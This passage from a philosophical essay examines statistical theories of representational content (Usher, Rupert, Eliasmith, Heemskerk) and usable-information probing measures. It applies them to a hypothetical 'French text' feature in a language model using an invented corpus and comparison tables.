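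In a passage Figdor quotes, Skyrms says that the states are "whatever the sender can discriminate" and that the available acts and payoffs shape the categories that evolve. For a feature, the sender would be the earlier layers of the network. These layers may distinguish individual words and punctuation marks, which would make the list very fine-grained. If we count only the distinction they make with this feature, there are two states, "active" and "inactive", and the content is again trivial.

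Payoffs offer a more promising way to choose the list of states. Birch considers treating two states as one if every act has the same payoff in both. He doubts that this would help much with animals, whose payoffs depend on very fine details of their surroundings. In pre-training, however, the payoff for a prediction depends only on which token comes next. The states would then be the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the feature's vector would have one entry per token. French words would tend to have positive entries, but the list of states would not include "the next word is French", which summarizes thousands of entries, or "the text is French".

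If a researcher instead supplies the four-way list from the table, the feature's functional content is clear. Suppose the later layers raise the probability of French words, which improves prediction by the same amount on every French token and worsens it on all others. The functional content is then about ⟨0.11, 0.89, 0, 0⟩, which means "French text". If the list had only "English" and "non-English", the gains on French tokens could outweigh the losses on other foreign languages, and the functional content would then be "non-English text".

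Birch's proposal depends on the list in the same way. Unlike the 2010 vector, it allows the feature to be wrong about a token. Among the tokens where the feature is active, it is wrong on 2,000 if the list is "French text" and "everything else", on 100 if the list is "non-English" and "English", and on 9,100 if the list is "French legal text" and "everything else".

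## Usher, Eliasmith and Rupert: content as the strongest statistical connection

Skyrms's vector includes every condition that a signal makes more or less probable. In another group of theories, a signal's content is only the condition with which it has the strongest statistical connection. If there is always a single such condition, a state can have determinate content without any appeal to what the state is for. It can also misrepresent, because it will sometimes occur when that condition is absent. The psychologist Marius Usher, the philosopher and engineer Chris Eliasmith and the philosopher Robert Rupert proposed the main versions around 2000.

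### Usher's two comparisons

The simplest rule would take a signal's content to be whatever is most probable given the signal. The philosopher Dan Lloyd built a theory around this idea, as Aizawa (1994) explains in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*. Alone, the rule gives odd results for animals that often raise false alarms. Suppose a predator is near a rabbit on 1 occasion in 100, and the rabbit's alarm state occurs on 90 percent of those occasions and 10 percent of the others. The probability of a predator given the alarm is then only about 0.08, so under this rule the alarm would represent safety.

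Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, avoids this by comparing probabilities in a different way. In the formulation that Artiga and Sebastián give in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, a state Rᵢ represents a thing Sᵢ if and only if, for every other thing Sⱼ and every other state Rⱼ,

P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ), and

P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ).

The first condition compares how probable a given state is when different things are present. The alarm has a probability of 0.9 when a predator is present and only 0.1 when none is, so it can represent a predator even though eleven alarms in twelve are false. The second condition compares how probable a given thing is when the animal is in different states. Suppose an animal has one state that responds mainly to dogs and another that responds to mammals in general. Dogs may trigger the second state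 as reliably as any other mammal, but a dog is more probable given the first, so only the first represents dogs.

Both conditions come from the log-ratio measure. Usher calls it mutual information, although that name usually refers to the measure's average over all combinations of things and states. For a fixed state Rᵢ, the measure for each candidate S is log [P(Rᵢ|S) / P(Rᵢ)]. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so only P(Rᵢ|S) affects the ranking. Usher also requires a causal connection between the thing and the state.

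The conditions concern how a state responds now, so its content can change without any change in its history. In a 2004 commentary, *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher discusses monkeys that learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs and then had to attend to other features of the animals. Some cells that had responded to cats came to respond to animals with long legs. Usher holds that these cells now represent long-legged animals, no matter how long the monkeys had trained on cats.

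### Rupert's success rates

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, relies on the first comparison alone. He assumes that people think in a system of mental symbols, and asks how the most basic of these symbols come to refer to natural kinds such as horses. A kind's *success rate* for a symbol is the share of occasions on which the person used that symbol, out of all the occasions on which the kind caused them to use any mental symbol. If horses caused a person to use some symbol on 100 occasions, and this one on 45 of them, the success rate of horses for this symbol is 0.45. On Rupert's theory, a symbol refers to the kind with the highest success rate for it.

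Perhaps only 5 percent of someone's thoughts of horses come from seeing a horse. Many of the rest come from conversation and reasoning. The success rate of horses can still exceed 99 percent, because people who see a horse nearly always think "horse". A cow may occasionally cause the same thought on a dark night, but cows have a very low success rate.

A mixed category such as "horses, or cows that look like horses in the dark" might have a high rate too. Rupert excludes it by letting only natural kinds compete. He counts a kind as natural if it is useful in a successful science, leaving out sciences that already rely on notions like meaning, because he wants to explain reference in terms of the things the remaining sciences posit. Solid objects that have shattered a windscreen, for example, are not a natural kind, because no science has a use for that grouping.

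The restriction also excludes some subcategories. Mammals have a low success rate for "tiger", since most mammals make people think of something else. But typical-looking tigers would have a higher rate than tigers in general. Rupert replies that typical-looking tigers are not a natural kind. He adds that kinds can share a symbol if their rates are roughly equal and well above those of other kinds, which would let "tiger" cover the other tigers too.

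### Eliasmith and the animal's perspective

In *Neurosemantics and Categories* (2005), Eliasmith holds that a neuron or group of neurons refers to the set of causes on which its whole range of responses depends most strongly, across all the conditions in which a stimulus can appear. He measures this dependence by mutual information. He takes causes to be things that transfer energy to the neurons or receive it from them, which excludes coincidences such as a clock in Ottawa striking twelve as Eliasmith goes to lunch in Montreal.

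He distinguishes what a neuron refers to from its content, by which he means the properties that it attributes to that thing. To find the content, we work out how to recover those properties from the neuron's responses. Eliasmith argues in another paper of 2005, *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, that researchers usually approach this from the wrong side. They present a known stimulus s, record the response r and estimate P(r|s). He calls this the observer's perspective. An animal has only the response and must work out what is out there, so from the animal's perspective the relevant probability is P(s|r). The two are related by

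P(s, r) = P(r|s) × P(s) = P(s|r) × P(r),

so a researcher who wants the full relation must also know how often each stimulus occurs in nature.

The choice of perspective changes the shape of the estimate in the blowfly. Researchers tethered a fly, moved a pattern in front of it, and recorded from a neuron called H1, about four synapses from the fly's light receptors. The best estimate of the neuron's response from the pattern's velocity follows an S-shaped curve, while the best estimate of velocity from the response is close to a straight line, which would be easier for later neurons to use.

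H1 also illustrates misrepresentation. Flashing several lights in quick succession can make the neuron fire as if something were moving. The flashes are the referent because the response depends most on them on that occasion. But the response depends most on velocity across all conditions, so it represents the flashes as having a velocity that they do not have. Eliasmith gives the same account of a cat that triggers someone's "dog" neurons. He rejects "dogs or this cat" as the referent because, across all conditions, this cat has a stronger connection with the person's "cat" neurons. That answer depends on comparing neurons, as Usher's second condition does.

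### How neuroscientists name neurons

Usher and Eliasmith both think their theories fit neuroscience better than theories based on evolutionary history do. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in cats' visual cortex that responded selectively to bars of a certain size and orientation. Later researchers used similar methods to find "face cells" in monkeys. In these experiments, researchers show an animal many stimuli and label each cell by the stimulus that excites it most, which is close to Usher's first comparison. Other researchers directly estimate the mutual information between stimuli and spikes.

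This is good evidence that neuroscientists choose the candidate with the strongest statistical connection to a cell's activity, but they choose from a limited set. As Eliasmith complains, experimenters tend to fix the set of possible stimuli in advance. They compare faces with hands or bars, and don't include the activity of the cell's own inputs among the candidates. The practice therefore supports a rule for choosing among candidates that someone has already selected, but a theory of content also has to explain that selection.

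### Bees and droneflies

Artiga and Sebastián make four objections to these theories, and the first concerns frequent error. Droneflies are harmless insects that predators avoid because they look like honeybees. Suppose a predator has a state that makes it avoid bees. The state occurs in response to 60 percent of bees and 60 percent of droneflies, and droneflies are more common. The state seems to represent bees and to be wrong more often than right. But the two insects tie on Usher's first condition, so on his theory the state represents neither.

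On this view, the state might even represent the mimic instead of bees. When most insects that look like bees are harmless, predators do well to risk attacking them, so bees could evolve to look less like their mimics. Droneflies might then trigger the state more reliably than bees do.

Artiga and Sebastián also object that, on these theories, someone could change the content of an animal's state just by killing some bees. This objection doesn't apply to Usher's first condition, which compares how reliably each insect triggers the state, however common the insect is. Suppose the state responds to 70 percent of bees and 60 percent of droneflies, and droneflies are nine times as common. Nearly nine in ten occurrences of the state are then mistakes, but bees still meet the condition because they trigger the state more reliably. The objection is stronger against Eliasmith's average, because mutual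 information weights each combination by how often it occurs. As bees become rare, the state's mutual information with their presence falls towards zero.

The tie and the reversal remain. Accepting that the predator represents droneflies would leave its behaviour unexplained, since it would be representing harmless food and refusing to eat it. Rupert comes close to accepting such a result in a case where males of another species trigger a female's "male of my species" symbol more reliably than males of her own. He says that it is unclear what the symbol represents if her mistakes do little harm, and that such animals are a poor guide to human thought. Artiga and Sebastián say that people could also apply their concept of a bee mostly to droneflies.

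Another reply is that the predator represents anything that looks like a bee. This may be right for a simple predator, but people can think about bees and not just about their appearance. The reply also suggests a second problem, that a state is usually more strongly connected statistically with appearances than with the things that have them.

### Content too close to the sensor

Counting only the strongest statistical connection avoids the problem of too many correlates, such as photoreceptor activity making it more probable that shops are open, but it tends to select the wrong correlate. Neuroscientists usually take the fusiform face area, a part of the brain, to represent faces. Faces affect it only through earlier stages of the visual system, including the thalamus. Artiga and Sebastián argue that its activity will therefore depend more strongly on activity in those stages than on faces,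 and that the theories imply that it represents other neurons.

The mathematics supports them. Let S be the presence of a face, R the activity in the face area, and n any pattern of activity in the earlier stages. If S affects R only through n, then

P(R|S) = P(R|n₁) × P(n₁|S) + P(R|n₂) × P(n₂|S) + …

This is a weighted average of the values of P(R|n), so it can't exceed the largest of them. Some earlier pattern therefore makes R at least as probable as a face does. Average mutual information also can't increase as a signal passes from one stage to the next.

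Eliasmith saw this problem and called it a kind of solipsism, since neurons would refer mainly to other neurons. He therefore excludes any cause that "falls under the computational description", by which he means the account of how neurons encode and transform signals. Artiga and Sebastián object that many theorists define computation as the processing of representations, in which case we would have to know what represents what before we could apply the restriction. They also think the restriction excludes too much, because some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body, and too little, because photons and face-like objects are outside the brain and so remain candidates.

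The charge of circularity is the weaker part of this reply, because Eliasmith could draw the boundary around the nervous system by anatomy, without deciding which neurons represent anything. But no such boundary distinguishes a face from a face-like object or from the light the face reflects.

Rupert's appeal to natural kinds doesn't solve the problem either. Light helps cause nearly every visual thought, so its success rate for any one of them is low. Rupert makes the same point about the heart, which helps cause every thought a person has. But a specific type of neural activity that nearly always leads to the thought of a face would have a very high success rate, and it could be a natural kind on Rupert's generous definition. Excluding neural types by definition would imply that nobody can think about them, but neuroscientists do.

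### Colours that look alike and senses that agree

Human eyes have three types of colour receptor, so surfaces that reflect different mixtures of wavelengths can have the same effect on them. Such colours are called metamers. Suppose a state in the visual cortex responds to two metamers but is slightly more probable given the first. It seems to represent either colour, yet the theories assign it only the first as its content, even if the second is nearly as common.

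The opposite problem arises when several states represent one thing. Some psychologists think that infants follow an object behind a screen more easily if they can both see and hear it move. Their view requires a visual state and an auditory state to represent the same path. But if the visual state makes that path even slightly more probable than the auditory state does, then under Usher's second condition the auditory state doesn't represent it.

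Rupert's allowance for near ties would help with the metamers, and one could relax the second condition in the same way. Artiga and Sebastián reply that near ties also arise from mistakes. If a predator responds almost equally to bees and droneflies, its state would then be ambiguous rather than mistaken. Eliasmith could treat the visual and auditory states as parts of one larger group of neurons. But sight and hearing sometimes indicate different locations for an object, and we would then want to say that one of them is wrong.

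### What makes a state a representation

The last objection is that these theories specify what a representation represents, but not which states are representations. Smoke and tree rings also depend most strongly on particular causes. Usher's causal requirement doesn't exclude them, because causal relations are also widespread.

Eliasmith limits his theory to nervous systems, but this only narrows its scope. His better answer is that the stimulus must be decodable from the neurons' activity, since otherwise the animal could not use that activity in place of the stimulus. Rupert lets psychology settle the question, so that a type of mental state refers to something if psychologists can explain more by assuming that it does. This is open to Egan's objection that content is only a useful gloss.

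Artiga and Sebastián conclude that such theories need some notion of function. They also warn that if function determines that a state represents faces, even though the state correlates more strongly with earlier neurons, it is unclear what the strength of the correlation contributes.

### Maximal mutual information

Heemskerk's (2024) doctoral thesis, *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, gives both notions a role. It defends maxMI, the theory that a representation's content is the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information. Heemskerk argues that some cognitive neuroscientists already follow this theory without stating it, citing their use of methods such as averaging the stimuli that came just before a neuron's spikes.

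Functions determine which items are candidates for content. Heemskerk uses the philosopher Robert Cummins's notion of function, in which a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the whole system, whatever the part's history. If the capacity is recognising faces, the candidates are items in the environment that could help to explain it, which excludes earlier neurons and the time of day. In a toy example in the thesis, Heemskerk calculates mutual information for the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears and the width of the mouth.

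Shea uses function to choose among correlations, whereas Heemskerk uses function to list the candidates and mutual information to choose among them. This is a good answer to the worry that correlation would play no role in determining content. But the result now depends on how we describe the capacity. "Recognising faces" and "sorting images by the arrangement of features" could describe the same performance, and under the second description pictures and masks would be candidates as much as faces are.

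### A feature in a network layer

For a feature in a language model, the problem of nearby causes is at its most severe. The activations one layer earlier, for the current token and those before it, determine whether the feature is active. So does the text itself, since the same text always produces the same activations. In the invented corpus, Usher's first condition gives this ranking:

| Candidate | Probability that the feature is active |
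|---|---|
| A matching pattern of activations one layer earlier | 1 |
| The exact text up to a token on which the feature is active | 1 |
| French legal text | 0.9 |
| French text of any kind | 0.4 |
| Non-English text of any kind | 0.05 |

At least 10,000 strings of text tie for first place in the table, one for each token on which the feature is active. Facts about the world affect the model only through text, so a feature for the city of Lyon depends at least as strongly on strings containing "Lyon" as on anything that happens there.

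The second condition is also a problem. Suppose another feature is active on 3,000 tokens, all of them French. A token is certain to be French given that feature but has only a 0.8 probability of being French given the original one, so the original feature can't represent French. Overlaps like this may be common, since sparse autoencoders can split features.

Excluding the earlier activations is easier in a network than in a brain. A researcher can specify every step from input to output as arithmetic, without deciding what any step represents, so the restriction isn't circular. But the restriction would still prevent a feature from representing something about the network itself, such as how close two possible next words are in probability.

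The strings are harder to exclude. If we exclude everything about text, the feature for Lyon could represent the city, but no feature could represent that a text is in French. If we allow text but exclude single strings, French legal text has a stronger statistical connection to a feature for French than French text in general does, much as typical-looking tigers have a stronger connection than tigers in general. Rupert's restriction would not help, because French is probably not a natural kind in his sense. His allowance for near ties would not help either, because 0.9 and 0.4 are far apart.

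Heemskerk's approach restricts the candidates in a more principled way, by the capacity we want to explain. If that capacity is replying in the user's language, the candidates are languages, which excludes both single strings and legal text. This leaves open whether the feature represents French, but it assumes that the feature represents a language and not, say, a set of common words, which was part of what we wanted to find out. A researcher who began with the capacity to predict the next token would have no reason to exclude the strings.

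A list of languages can also include a case like that of the droneflies. Suppose 2,000 tokens in the corpus are in Walloon, a relative of French spoken in Belgium, and the feature is active on 1,900 of them. It responds to 95 percent of Walloon and only 40 percent of French, so Usher's first condition selects Walloon, although four-fifths of the feature's activity is on French. Average mutual information would select French, because French is much more common in the corpus. Artiga and Sebastián criticise this dependence on frequency in the case of the bees, but here it gives the more natural label.

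## Usable information: what a limited decoder can extract

The same text always produces the same activations, which is why exact strings of text tied for first place among the candidates for the French-text feature. Researchers who measure information inside language models ran into a related problem, because by the standard measure a network's activations carry exactly as much information about any property of a text as the text itself does. The measure therefore can't show what the network's processing has achieved. Eliasmith and Heemskerk deal with nearby causes by restricting the candidates for content, whereas machine learning researchers restricted the decoder, which is whatever recovers the property from the activations.

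### Probes and mutual information

In a probing experiment, a researcher freezes a network's weights, runs labelled text through it and trains a probe to predict the labels from the activations. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a translation model for English and French. Nobody can tell which language the input was in by looking at the numbers in the model's first hidden layer. If a probe learns to predict the language from those numbers, they carry information about it.

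Many researchers preferred simple probes, because a complex one might learn the task by itself and reveal little about the network. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy. They take the goal of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a property T, such as a word's part of speech, and the activation R:

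I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T), the entropy, is the average uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but a probe provides a limit. Its loss on a word is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, and the loss it can expect on new data is never lower than H(T | R). So

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's expected loss).

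A probe with a lower loss gives a closer estimate of the mutual information, so on this view researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits. A probe on the activations of BERT, a language model, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the mutual information is at least about 3.38 bits.

### Why the activations carry what the sentence carries

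The argument that this number says nothing special about BERT has three steps:

1. Applying a function to data can't increase its mutual information with anything else. This is the data processing inequality. The activations are a function of the sentence, so they carry at most as much information about T as the sentence does.
2. Suppose that no two sentences ever produce the same activations. Then there is also a function that takes the activations back to the sentence.
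3. The inequality applies to this second function too, so the sentence carries at most as much information about T as the activations do.

The two amounts are therefore equal. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. The conclusion holds for any code that gives each sentence its own value, even one that numbers the sentences in random order.

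In 2020 the second step was an assumption. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) has since proved it for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models but not BERT. The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the network's weights. Because the network's components are smooth in a strong sense, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. The first case is ruled out because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. Gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the probability-zero set either. So with probability 1, different prompts produce different activations, even at the last token alone.

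Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for pairs of prompts with the same activations among 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) and found none in any model or layer they tested. Their algorithm for recovering a prompt tries tokens one position at a time until the activations match. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying the tokens in random order took more than an hour. A correct answer always exists, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also explains, and the difficulty is computing it.

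This argument applies to whole activations but not to a single feature. The French-text feature is inactive on 990,000 tokens of the invented corpus, and nobody could recover those tokens from that fact, so its mutual information with French is limited. The uncertainty about whether a token is French is 0.14 bits on average, and knowing whether the feature is active reduces it to 0.10, so the mutual information is 0.04 bits. Mutual information can therefore differ between features, even though it is the same for all invertible layers.

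Pimentel's experiments also suggest that the measure leaves out how easily a probe can extract information. In six of eleven languages, probes for part of speech did no better with BERT's activations than with a fixed vector for each word. In theory this can't happen, because the activations determine the word, but the probes had limited data and couldn't extract everything. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make information easier to extract, and they call for a precise definition of ease.

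### The best predictor in a permitted family

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. They begin with a permitted family V, which is a set of functions that each take an input X and return probabilities for a property Y. All linear probes would be one such family. They then define two kinds of uncertainty:

- H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any function in V can reach when it receives X.
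- H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any function in V can reach when it receives no input.

Usable information, which they call predictive V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If a function in the family V outputs a particular set of probabilities for some input, V must also contain a function that outputs those probabilities for every input. A predictor can then always ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

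Suppose two activations, a and b, are each +1 or −1 at random, and the property Y is that they have the same sign. Together they determine Y, so their mutual information with Y is 1 bit. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a and b and turns it into a probability. No choice of weights does better than answering 50 percent every time, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer computes the product ab, which is +1 exactly when the signs agree, a linear probe on that layer can extract the whole bit.

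The usable information has grown from 0 to 1 even though the second layer received only a and b. Xu and colleagues give encryption as an example. Anyone with unlimited computing power could work out a message from its encrypted form, so the two have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But for a reader with realistic computing power, decrypting the message creates usable information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about words, since the inequality holds for mutual information but not for usable information, which is a different quantity.

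Usable information also depends on which variable is being predicted from which. In the example, a linear probe extracts nothing about Y from a and b. A similar probe that predicts the pair from Y can rule out two of the four possible pairs, so it extracts 1 bit. Cryptography relies on much larger differences of this kind, using functions that are easy to compute but believed to be hard to invert.

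Finally, the amount of usable information in a layer is defined only relative to a family of decoders, such as linear probes or small networks. For example, a probe that could multiply its inputs would have found the full bit in the first layer.

### Pointwise values for single cases

Usable information is an average over many cases. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a version for a single input x with the correct label y:

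PVI(x → y) = log₂ ( g′[x](y) / g[∅](y) ).

Here g′ is the best predictor in the family when it receives inputs, and g is the best one without them. This is the log-ratio measure that Scarantino and Skyrms use, with g′ supplying the posterior and g the prior. Both probabilities come from models that a researcher trained.

The difference matters when the value is negative. One of the datasets asks whether English sentences are acceptable. For "Wash you!", labelled "no", the pointwise value was −4.6. After reading the sentence, the model gave this label about 1/25 of the probability given by the predictor that saw no sentence. A log-ratio from true probabilities can also be negative, when a signal is misleading, but a negative pointwise value might only reflect a poor predictor or a wrong label. Ethayarajh and colleagues used low values to find mislabelled examples. The values also vary between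 models. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation between models' values was above 0.8, but on the acceptability dataset it was only 0.40 to 0.65.

Suppose the probe's only input is whether the French-text feature is active. On active tokens, the pointwise values then match the two entries in Skyrms's vector, 5.3 for "French text" and −2.3 for "everything else".

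They match because a probe with only two possible inputs needs only two probabilities, and any ordinary family of probes includes one with the right pair. So for an on/off feature, usable information equals mutual information, and all three labels keep the information they had. The restriction on the decoder starts to matter if the probe also receives the size of the coefficient. Suppose the coefficient is large on French legal text, small on other French text and zero elsewhere. A linear probe's probability can only rise or only fall as the coefficient grows, so the probe can set a boundary for "French" or for "French legal text", but it can't fully extract "French and not legal", which covers only the middle values. The restriction therefore counts against some awkward labels, but it doesn't decide between "French" and "French legal text", the two a researcher would seriously consider.

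A decoder can extract information about one property by detecting a narrower one. In a dataset of posts labelled for hate speech, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 possibly offensive words contained most of the information about the label that BERT could use. A model could therefore predict hate speech successfully by relying largely on a list of words, just as a feature that predicts French might respond only to "dans" and "est".

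### Shorter codes and separate baselines

Two other proposals from the same period tried to improve on accuracy as a measure of probes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. They measure the description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including the bits for the probe itself. If the activations have a clear structure with respect to the labels, a simple probe is enough and the message is short. For one layer of ELMo, an early language model, probes reached 97.5 percent accuracy on parts of speech and 91.9 percent on labels assigned to words at random. The description lengths were much further apart, at 85 and 470 kilobits.

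Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, wanted to know what an activation adds to a baseline B that already predicts the property fairly well, such as a fixed vector for the word. They train one probe on B alone and another on B together with the activation φ(X), and compare the losses:

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X)).

The older method trains a probe on the activation alone and subtracts the baseline's score, so it penalises a layer for discarding information the baseline already supplies. By that method, ELMo's first contextual layer added 0.20 bits about part of speech and its second only 0.16. By the conditional method, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss came from information already available in the word vector. Outside interpretability, *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses the same kind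 of quantity to compare how much different descriptions of a person help a model predict that person's ratings.

### Recent tests of the dependence on a decoder

Two layers that differ under one family of decoders can be nearly the same under a larger family. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers by trying to predict one layer's activations from the other's. They used three families of functions. The strictest allowed only rotations and reflections, the next also allowed a change of scale, and the loosest allowed any linear map with a constant added. For every pair, the measured similarity increased as the family grew.

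They also used parts of real networks as decoders, in a method called stitching. A small trained map converts one network's activations into a form that the final stage of a second network can read, while that final stage stays fixed. Almudévar and Ortega prove that the increase in loss, compared with giving the final stage its own network's activations, is a form of conditional usable information. It measures how much more that decoder can extract from the second network's activations beyond what it can get from the first network's. The maps often worked well in one direction and badly in the other.

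Another experiment used images with 100 narrow labels, grouped into 20 broad ones. Layers that were interchangeable for predicting the narrow labels were almost always interchangeable for the broad ones, because anyone who can work out the narrow label can look up its broad label. Similarly, a decoder that can identify a text's language can also say whether the text is non-English, so usable information has the nesting that Dretske accepted. These experiments covered only image classifiers, and Almudévar and Ortega leave open the question of transformers and language.

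Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also define information for an observer with limited computing power, but without naming a property to predict. They look for the program that describes a dataset most briefly, counting both the length of the program and the bits needed to encode the data with it, among programs that run within a time limit T:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

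The length of P* is the *epiplexity*, the structure that the observer can find in the data. The second term is what remains random for that observer. For example, a good pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string. The string's Shannon entropy is at most the length of the seed, but to an observer without the seed, nearly every bit looks random and there is almost no structure to learn. Unlike usable information, epiplexity doesn't require choosing a label in advance. But it measures only the amount of structure, not what that structure is about, so it can't give a feature content.

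### Whether usable information is natural

Natural information is supposed to depend on relations in the world, while usable information also depends on an observer's ability to predict. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "an observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) adds that the linear version measures what a linear model can use from a particular representation, not the information in the underlying distribution.

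Usable information is relative to an observer, but it is objective in the same way as Scarantino's information. It depends on the permitted family of decoders, as Scarantino's depends on background data. Once the family and the probabilities are fixed, the amount of usable information is fixed too.

A permitted family differs from background data in that it limits what a receiver can compute, not what the receiver knows. When a message is encrypted with a public key that everyone knows, the key and the encrypted text together determine the original message. If probability is the degree of belief that the evidence makes rational, as Scarantino suggests, the encrypted text makes the original message certain, even for a spy who could never work it out, yet the usable information is close to zero for any realistic family.

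Scarantino's theory could accommodate this by adding a third term for ability. Conditional probing already comes close to this version, since the baseline B resembles background data and V limits what the probe can do with it. The addition would suit Scarantino and Piccinini's aim of explaining behaviour, because information an animal cannot extract does not help explain what it does.

Millikan's theory already takes ability into account, because an animal must be able to recognise a sign to use it. One could read a permitted family as an exact statement of what a user can recognise. But Millikan's users are real creatures, or parts of creatures, with a history of encounters, whereas a family can be any set of functions that meets one mild condition. Usable information has no rule for choosing the decoder, much as Shea's 2007 definition had none for choosing the domain. Unless something about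 the network settles which decoder to use, the amount of usable information in an activation reflects the researcher's choice of probe.

### The network's later layers as the decoder

The obvious way to fill the gap is to use the network's own decoder. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four conditions that people often confuse: a state carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, it is in a usable format, and the system uses it. Signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object someone is looking at, but the format is poor until the brain has processed it further. A successful linear probe shows that information is present and in a format that *some* simple decoder could use. If the system has no such decoder, the probe has measured only what an engineer can learn from the activations.

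One defense of linear probes is that a later layer begins by multiplying the activations by its own weights, so it could pick up in a single step any property that a linear probe can extract. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. On this view, a linear probe tests one particular hypothesis.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, make the hypothesis more specific. They argue that a probe meant to measure how much a component could extract should have exactly the same form as that component. They chose the attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words by assigning a weight to each pair of words. Their probe uses these weights to predict a sentence's syntax tree, which records which word depends on which. They trained the probe's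 parameters from scratch. English sentences contained an estimated 31.2 bits about their trees, of which the probe extracted up to 28.0 from BERT. A small change to the probe, requiring it to treat each pair of words symmetrically as some earlier probes did, reduced this to 23 bits.

They then replaced the trained probe with BERT's own attention heads, and no head produced weights that closely resembled a syntax tree. Different heads might use different parts of the tree, but the experiment could not establish that. It showed only that components of this form *could* extract most of the tree.

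*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives a simple example of the same gap. Two systems have access to the same 1 bit of usable information, but one classifies every case correctly and the other is wrong half the time. They get the same score because the measure depends on the best predictor in the family, which a system doesn't have to contain. Restricting the second system's family to predictors that ignore the signal would reduce its usable information to zero, but to justify that restriction we would first have to know that the system doesn't use the signal.

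For a language model, we could go as far as restricting the decoder to the later layers with their actual weights, plus the option of ignoring the feature. This removes the engineer's freedom to choose, but it also changes what we can measure. The later layers output probabilities for the next token, not a probability that the text is French. We could measure how much the feature improves next-token prediction by intervening on the network to remove the feature's effect. That would show how useful the feature is to the model, but the calculation would not involve the labels "French text", "French legal text" or "non-English text".

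To bring the labels back, a researcher must add a final step that turns the network's output into an answer about language, such as summing the probabilities of all French words. But this sum estimates the probability that the next word is French. To infer the language of the text so far, the researcher must also assume how the two are related, and that assumption is part of the researcher's decoder, not the network's.

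## How the choice of measure changes the content

Even if everyone agreed on the corpus, the labels and the decoder, the label a feature carries the *most* information about could still depend on how we measure information. Philosophers have used several measures, and for the French-text feature, each of the three labels ranks first on at least one of them.

### Where the theories agree

The theories mostly agree on whether a signal carries positive information about a condition. Shea's 2007 definition and the Probability Raising Thesis compare the probability of a condition C when a signal R occurs with its probability when R does not occur. Shea's 2018 book, Scarantino and Skyrms instead compare the probability of C when R occurs with the prior probability of C. The two comparisons always give the same answer if R is neither certain nor impossible. Otherwise, one of the conditional probabilities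 is undefined.

The proof uses the fact that the prior is an average of P(C|R) and P(C|not R), with weights P(R) and P(not R). If we subtract this average from P(C|R), we get

P(C|R) − P(C) = P(not R) × [P(C|R) − P(C|not R)].

P(not R) is positive, so the left side is positive exactly when the bracket is. For French text, the equation is 0.78 = 0.99 × 0.788. So if we set aside Shea's requirements about domains and common reasons, all these theories give the same yes-or-no answers about positive information.

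For a single feature, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking of labels either. If we subtract, every label's score changes by the same factor, 0.99. If we divide, the factor differs between labels, but their order stays the same. When the feature is active, the probability of French legal text is 90 times its prior and 891 times its probability when the feature is inactive. For French text the figures are 40 and 66, and for non-English text they are both about 5. Switching between subtracting and dividing can change the order.

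### Five measures of one feature

The table applies five measures to the invented corpus. The last three rows are in bits.

| Measure | French legal text | French text | Non-English text | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.99 | Non-English |
| Posterior minus prior | 0.089 | 0.78 | 0.79 | Non-English |
| Log-ratio measure | 6.49 | 5.32 | 2.31 | French legal |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 6.6 | 7.6 | 8.6 | Non-English |
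| Mutual information | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.022 | French |

The calculations for French text are as follows:

- Posterior: 8,000 / 10,000 = 0.80
- Posterior minus prior: 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78
- Log-ratio measure: log₂ (0.80 / 0.02) = log₂ 40 ≈ 5.32
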